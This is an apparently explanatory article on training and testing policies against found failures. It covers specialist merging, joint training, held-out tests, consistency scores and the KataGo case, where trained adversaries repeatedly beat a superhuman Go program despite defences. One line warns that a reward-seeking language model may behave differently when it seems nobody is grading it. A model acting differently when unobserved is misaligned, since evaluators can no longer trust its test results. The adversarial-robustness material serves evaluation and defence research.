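E_k is the average over the inputs to specialist k's layer while the specialist processes its own answers. The merged weights that minimize the total squared error can be computed exactly, without gradient steps. For example, if a single weight is 3 in the mathematics specialist and 1 in the code specialist, and the average squared input is 9 in mathematics and 1 in code, the best merged weight is (3 × 9 + 1 × 1)/10 = 2.8. Its total squared error is 3.6, compared with 10 for the plain average of 2.

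Yang and colleagues merged a mathematics specialist and a code specialist, each with seven billion parameters, using 256 practice problems per subject. The merged model averaged 61.1% over five mathematics and two code benchmarks, compared with 59.8% for the mathematics specialist and 53.6% for the code specialist. But it scored slightly less than two points below each specialist in that specialist's own subject, with 55.2% against 56.9% in mathematics and 75.8% against 77.7% in code.

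The choice of answers had a large effect. A few of the mathematics specialist's answers repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. These answers contained a large share of the tokens, so the merged layers fitted the repetition at the expense of useful reasoning. Removing them raised the merged policy's performance on a hard mathematics competition from the level achieved by simply adding the specialists' changes to about the level of the mathematics specialist.

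Both approaches require specialists with the same architecture and starting model. Unlike them, distillation can train a student that is larger than its specialists, or one that receives only camera images when the specialists receive an object's exact position.

### The case for joint training

Joint training is simpler because nobody has to decide which scenarios belong together, and failures found by an automatic search often have no obvious grouping. Distillation needs a label for every training prompt to select the right specialist, and the robot method of Jiang and colleagues needed a label for every critical phase. The finished student runs without these labels, but a wrong label during training would make the student learn from a specialist that may be poor at that scenario.

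Joint training can also need less training in total, because a skill learned in one scenario helps in others during training. Park and colleagues support this with a comparison in which they trained the same eight-billion-parameter model jointly on four puzzles and separately on each one.

| Reinforcement learning of the same model | Total updates | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate runs | 600 | 41.8% |
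| One joint run | 300 | 47.7% |

The joint run gave each puzzle half as much practice as the separate runs did, yet its average success rate was higher on all four. Training four separate specialists would have been wasteful here, except to use them as teachers. Korniak and colleagues' robot experiments with 16 tasks support the same conclusion.

Specialists can also lack behaviour that the generalist needs, such as finding out which scenario it is in. If two scenarios look identical but require different actions, the specialists will give the generalist contradictory training targets.

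### What decides the choice

The published comparisons answer different questions because they hold different things equal.

| Study | Equal for the methods compared | Not equal |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | The student's starting model, rollouts and updates | Specialists' training is extra, and the specialists are smaller than the student |
| Lee and colleagues | Reinforcement-learning updates | Training on recordings is extra, and the policies have different inputs and networks |
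| Jiang and colleagues | Robot rollouts, including the specialists' | The specialists need phase labels |
| Liang and colleagues | Updates and batch size of the trained merging methods | There is no jointly trained policy to compare with |

None of them compares specialists plus merging with joint training at the same total computation, so it is unclear whether joint training would catch up if it received all the computation that the specialists used. Extra updates may achieve little if the joint policy has really plateaued, but they could help if it is still improving.

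For this reason, the progress of the joint run is the best guide to whether to train specialists. As long as every scenario is improving, specialists add work without an obvious benefit. If some scenarios have stalled, a control run that trains on one of them alone shows whether a specialist could do better. If the control run fails too, there is nothing to merge, and the scenario needs hints, resets or easier variants. If it succeeds, the engineer can train specialists for the stalled groups only, starting from copies of the joint policy, and use the joint policy as the teacher for the scenarios it already handles well.

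How to merge the specialists depends on the aim. Plain on-policy distillation is enough to match specialists of the same size, provided that each specialist gets equal weight and a frozen copy protects existing skills. When the student is more capable than its teachers, training should still include a reward. When the specialists share a starting model, averaging their weights first and testing the result on each group of scenarios takes almost no compute. If the average already comes close to the specialists on every group, a short round of distillation may be enough to finish the merge.

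## Testing the policy on failures it was not trained on

A policy that succeeds in every scenario on the original list of failures may still have the weakness that caused them. It can learn a separate response to each scenario and make the same mistake when a scenario changes slightly. For example, the language model that Samvelyan fine-tuned did well on held-out prompts but remained vulnerable to a new search.

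The list of failures is also out of date by the time training ends, because a search found them in an older version of the policy. The new version may fail in scenarios that the old one handled.

### Four tests

Suppose a robot hand used to drop mugs whose handles pointed away from it, and engineers have trained it on 50 such scenes. They can then run four tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Old scenarios.** The hand picks up objects it could already handle, including those from failures that engineers fixed earlier. A lower success rate than before indicates forgetting.
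2. **Held-out scenarios of the same kind.** The hand picks up new mugs at new angles. If it fails, it may have memorised the 50 scenes.
3. **Held-out kinds.** The hand picks up pans and jugs, which also have handles but did not appear in training. Success suggests that it learned something general about handles.
4. **A fresh search.** A program looks for new scenes in which the trained policy fails.

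Engineers should set the held-out scenarios aside before training starts and split them by origin. MADRID, for example, makes new football positions by slightly shifting stored ones, so its archive may contain near-copies. If one copy goes into training and another into the test, the policy can pass the test from memory. All positions descended from the same one should therefore go into the same set. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) follows this principle with questions for language models. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four closely related ones, with 28 complete families published and the other 108 kept private.

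Testing a policy on kinds of failure it was not trained on requires grouping the failures by cause. With five groups, the most thorough approach is to train five policies, each on four of the groups, and test each policy on the remaining group. Holding out only one group takes a single training run, but the result then depends heavily on which group that is.

A held-out set also stops being a fair test once engineers use it to choose between versions of the policy. If 20 saved versions all have a true success rate of 80% and each gets 100 test rollouts, the best result will be about 87% by luck alone. Engineers therefore need one set of scenarios for choosing a version and another for the final test.

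The fresh search can use a regret-based adversary like MADRID or a program trained to defeat the policy. MADRID takes little enough compute to run after every round of training, while a trained adversary takes more and is more useful as a final check. Some of the failures either one finds will be due to chance, so every failure should be tested again.

### How KataGo failed

The clearest example of a policy that passes the easier tests and fails the last one is KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself and became superhuman. In work published in 2023, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won 97% of those games, although human amateurs could easily beat the adversary.

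In *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary forms a group of stones that KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own, and the adversary then surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't, and it still predicts a win many moves after the ring can no longer be saved.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of fixing this weakness. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, which could query its network but not see its weights. Go should be a favourable case for a fix, because the program is very strong, an opponent has a limited set of legal moves, and people can easily learn to avoid the mistake.

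### Training on known losing positions

KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from hand-written positions that contained such rings, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The program trained this way never lost to the original adversary.

Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the defended program, using 8% as much compute as the defence had used. This raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92% and changed its strategy only slightly.

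They also trained an adversary from an early version that had not yet learned to attack rings, and it found a different kind of mistake. KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. The network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, so missing information does not explain the mistake.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new adversaries to the training data. One adversary's win rate then fell from 65% to 3%, and the other's from 91% to 0% in 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned another adversary against the May 2024 version, and it won 75% of games after 293 GPU-days of further training. That was less than 1% of the compute that had gone into KataGo, or 9% including the earlier training of the adversary it started from.

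### Nine rounds of attack and defence

*Iterated adversarial training* repeats this cycle automatically. Each round trains the defender against the latest adversary, then trains the adversary against the improved defender. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo. In each round the defender played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

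The defender soon won over 95% of games against each adversary it trained on. It also kept beating earlier adversaries, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to keeping the games from all previous rounds in the training data. But it lost some strength in ordinary play. With equal search, the undefended 2022 version won 66% of games against the final defender. Testing only against the known adversaries would have missed this loss.

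The researchers then trained two new adversaries that had no access to the defender's earlier versions. One won 81% of games after training with under 5% of the compute used to train the defender and the adversaries from earlier rounds. The other won 91% and began each game by passing several times. *Iterated adversarial training*, the project's page on this defence, reports that changing one KataGo setting is enough to defeat this adversary, but that training with the changed setting would probably have produced a different successful one.

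### Changing the network

KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points on the board first and from distant points only after many layers. Such a network might learn to judge whether stones are safe using a local rule that fails on a large ring. In a *transformer*, distant parts of the board can exchange information directly in every layer. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a transformer from scratch to play Go, and estimated that it reached the level of the best human players when it used a lot of search.

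A fine-tuned adversary still beat the transformer in 78% of games. The original adversary, which had never played against the transformer, won 2.5% at a lower search setting. However, fine-tuning the adversary took about 400 GPU-days, which is a lot compared with the 563 spent training the transformer. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would be safe.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, reported a more encouraging result for a network that alternates the two designs, which lowered the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 known games by the original adversary. KataGo's first defence also passed this kind of test on old failures. The result does not show how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

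The table gives the adversaries' win rates against each defended program. Search is measured in *visits*, the number of steps the program takes to explore possible continuations before each move. A blank means the paper's main results give no figure.

| Defence | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original | | 97% | |
| Known positions (December 2023) | Two-stone mistake | 91% | | |
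| Known positions (December 2023) | Fine-tuned ring attack | | 65% | 27% |
| Known positions (May 2024) | Fine-tuned ring attack | | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | New, from an early version | 81% | 4% | |
| Nine rounds | New, from the original | 91% | 5% | |
| Nine rounds | Trained through all nine rounds | | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer | Fine-tuned ring attack | | | 78% |

### Why the fixes stayed narrow

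Most of the new attacks still used rings, but the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A person who learns to defend against one version knows how to beat them all. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the network learned from one version did not carry over well to the next. It had trained on particular kinds of ring but had not learned to recognise rings in general.

They suspect self-play is part of the cause. A program that only plays an opponent of the same strength that evaluates positions the same way may explore too little, and settle on a way of judging stones that fails for rings. The experiments don't establish this, because the transformer also learned by self-play. Ju and colleagues' results suggest that self-play is not the whole explanation. Their ordinary convolutional network learned from a million games between strong human players, and the attack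 still had a 70% chance of success. Rings may be too rare in either kind of game.

More search made attacks harder. Even before any defence, the original adversary's win rate fell from 97% at 4,096 visits to 72% at ten million. Against the nine-round defender, the two new adversaries almost stopped winning when the defender's search rose from 512 to 4,096 visits, so a user who can run that much search gets real protection from these two attacks. Even 512 visits is a strong setting, since Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64.

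That protection did not hold against the adversary trained through all nine rounds, which won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. If the researchers had trained only the two new adversaries, the defender would have looked safe at that setting. One failed search is therefore weak evidence that a policy has no serious weaknesses. It is better to run several searches from different starting points and report the compute each one used. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the least compute needed to train a successful adversary. An experiment can only put an upper limit on this amount, since an attack using less compute may exist.

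The win rates also don't estimate how often KataGo loses to ordinary opponents, who don't train against it for hundreds of GPU-days. For a robot with no opponent, an engineer also needs to know how often the scenes found by the search occur in use.

KataGo has since changed its network design, and its training site reported on 15 September 2026 that training with new transformer models was "fast and healthy". There appears to be no published test of these models against a newly trained adversary. A transformer alone did not remove the weakness in 2024, so the new models' greater playing strength is not good evidence that it is gone.

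Tseng and colleagues report one hopeful result, that defending against a fixed attack took little compute. The attacks in their nine rounds used 18 times as much compute as the defence. The researchers suggest that faster ways of finding varied attacks might make it possible to train on enough of them. Another option is to train against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of the same program.

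### Consistency across repeats and variants

A single success in a held-out scenario doesn't show that the policy will succeed there again. Kelly and colleagues measured consistency with questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families, each with one original and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same skill. The researchers asked 18 language models every question six times.

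If c of the six answers are correct, the estimated chance that four attempts in a row all succeed is

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items from n. Multiplying this value over the four questions gives the family score, the chance that 16 attempts, four at each question, all succeed. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six. Its average success rate is 23/24, or 96%, but its family score is only 5/15, or 33%.

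The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and their family scores averaged 86%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six attempts, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. These two kinds of failure need different remedies. If a policy always fails one variant, an engineer can change one detail at a time to find the cause. If it fails only occasionally, it may help to train more on that scenario or to check the result before the agent acts on it.

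The average success rate doesn't show whether a policy fails at random or consistently fails a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right in 97.8% of single attempts. If its mistakes had been spread randomly across the questions, 16 attempts would all succeed only 70% of the time. Its actual family score was 92.4%, because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always failed.

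Testing only one variant from each family would miss many of these failures. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one variant. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three variants combined.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, so the 86% is not an estimate of reliability on easy questions in general. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

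For a robot or a game-playing agent, repeats are rollouts of the same scenario with different random seeds, and variants are small changes in position, lighting or timing. The policy should be tested with the same settings it will have in use. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its family score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. A reward-seeking language model may also behave differently when the context suggests that nobody is grading it, so test conditions should resemble normal use as closely as possible.

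### How much a clean test proves

The 3/n rule for scenarios that always fail also applies to tests with no failures. If a policy completes n independent trials without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because (1 − p)ⁿ is about 0.05 when p = 3/n. For 300 trials the limit is 1%, so a robot that passed them all could still drop about ten objects in every 1,000 grasps.

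| Failures in 300 independent trials | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

Kelly and colleagues' results have the same limitation. Several models solved at least one question in each of the 136 families, but the 95% interval for that perfect score starts at 97.3%.

Trials are often not independent. Suppose the 300 rollouts consist of ten attempts at each of 30 scenarios, and the policy either always succeeds or always fails in a given scenario. The test then contains only 30 independent results, and the policy could still fail in up to 9.5% of such scenarios. Running 300 different scenarios once each is a better way to estimate the overall failure rate. Repeats are useful for measuring consistency within a scenario.

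The limit also applies only to scenarios drawn in the same way as the test scenarios. After the developer's update, KataGo lost none of 200 games to the adversary that exploited the two-stone mistake. By the same formula, its loss rate against that adversary was below about 1.5% at the search setting used in those games. This limit does not apply to an adversary trained afterwards, and the next one won most of its games.

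Comparing two policies takes less testing if both run in the same scenarios with the same random seeds. Suppose the old policy solves 90 of 100 old scenarios and the new one solves 82. If each policy ran in a separate sample of scenarios, a difference this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. Now suppose both ran in the same 100 scenarios, and ten results changed from success to failure while two changed from failure to success. A split at least that uneven among those 12 changes would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, so the evidence of forgetting is stronger.

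### Results for each group

The mean hides large differences between groups of questions in Kelly and colleagues' results. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's overall family score was 68.9%, but it scored 93.3% on mathematical and rule-following tasks and 47.9% on vision tasks. The mean can also hide differences between policies. GPT-6 Astra scored three points higher than Gemini 4 Carbon overall, but five points lower on the mathematical tasks and 11 points higher on spatial ones. Anyone choosing between them for a particular job would need the separate scores.

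Every report of results should therefore give the success rate for each scenario or group, the lowest of these rates, their mean, and the number of rollouts used to calculate each figure. The best score on reasoning and language tasks was 88.9%, but this group had only 18 families, and the 95% interval ran from 72% to 100%.

The lowest group score can be low just by chance. If a policy has a true success rate of 90% in each of 20 groups and gets 50 rollouts per group, the lowest measured score will be about 81% on average. An engineer might spend time on a weakness that doesn't exist. New rollouts in the lowest-scoring group show whether its true success rate is lower than the others.

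Failures in which the model gives no answer should have their own column. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Refusals are still failures for a user, but training the model to count objects would not fix them.

### Which baselines to run

A final success rate means little without something to compare it with. Four baselines are particularly useful:

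- **The policy before the latest training.** It should take all the same tests, since a held-out scenario that the old policy could already solve is no evidence of improvement.
- **Specialists.** If they train until they level off, the gap between them and the generalist shows the cost of sharing one policy.
- **Joint training with equal compute.** An ordinary joint run gets all the computation that the new method used, including failed runs, searches for failures, specialists and merging.
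- **Uniform sampling.** This baseline shows whether a more complicated rule for choosing scenarios made any difference.

A fair baseline for adversarial training should get as much computation as the defender and the adversaries combined. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the eight new adversaries took about 4,100, so ordinary training should get about 4,400. If that baseline did equally well on new attacks, the extra training would explain the improvement and the adversaries would have been unnecessary.

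Each method also needs several training runs with different random seeds. More test rollouts reduce the uncertainty about one trained policy, but they don't show whether the next run would produce an equally good one.

### From results to the next step

The causes in this table are the most likely ones, and the next step will often confirm or exclude them.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Next step |
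|---|---|---|
| Listed failures solved, old scenarios worse | Forgetting or interference | Put old scenarios back into the mixture, or use a frozen copy of the old policy as a teacher |
| Listed failures solved, held-out scenarios of the same kind fail | Memorised solutions | Train on many varied scenarios built around each failure |
| Same kind solved, held-out kinds fail | A skill that works only for that kind | Add more kinds, and check how quickly the policy learns a new one |
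| Held-out tests passed, but a fresh search finds variants of the old failure | Training covered only part of the weakness | Add the new failures, widen the range of variants, then search again from a different starting point |
| A fresh search finds a new kind of failure | The first search missed it, or training created it | Test the old policy there too, then group the new failures by cause |
| The policy sometimes fails a scenario it usually solves | Incomplete learning or random action choices | Train more on that scenario, reduce randomness, or check results before acting |
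| One variant always fails and similar ones succeed | A specific detail of that variant | Change one detail at a time |
| The mean rises and one group gets worse | Other groups dominate the updates | Give the group more weight, and measure its gradients |
| Specialists succeed, the generalist fails | Interference or missing information | Compare the inputs, then try a larger network or merge the specialists |
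| Specialists and the generalist both fail | No solution, no first success, or too little training | Check solvability, then try hints, resets, easier variants or longer training |
| Joint training with equal compute does as well as the new method | The extra computation caused the gain | Use the simpler method |
| Several well-funded searches find little | The fix holds against those searches | Report their budgets, and search again after every change to the policy or its settings |
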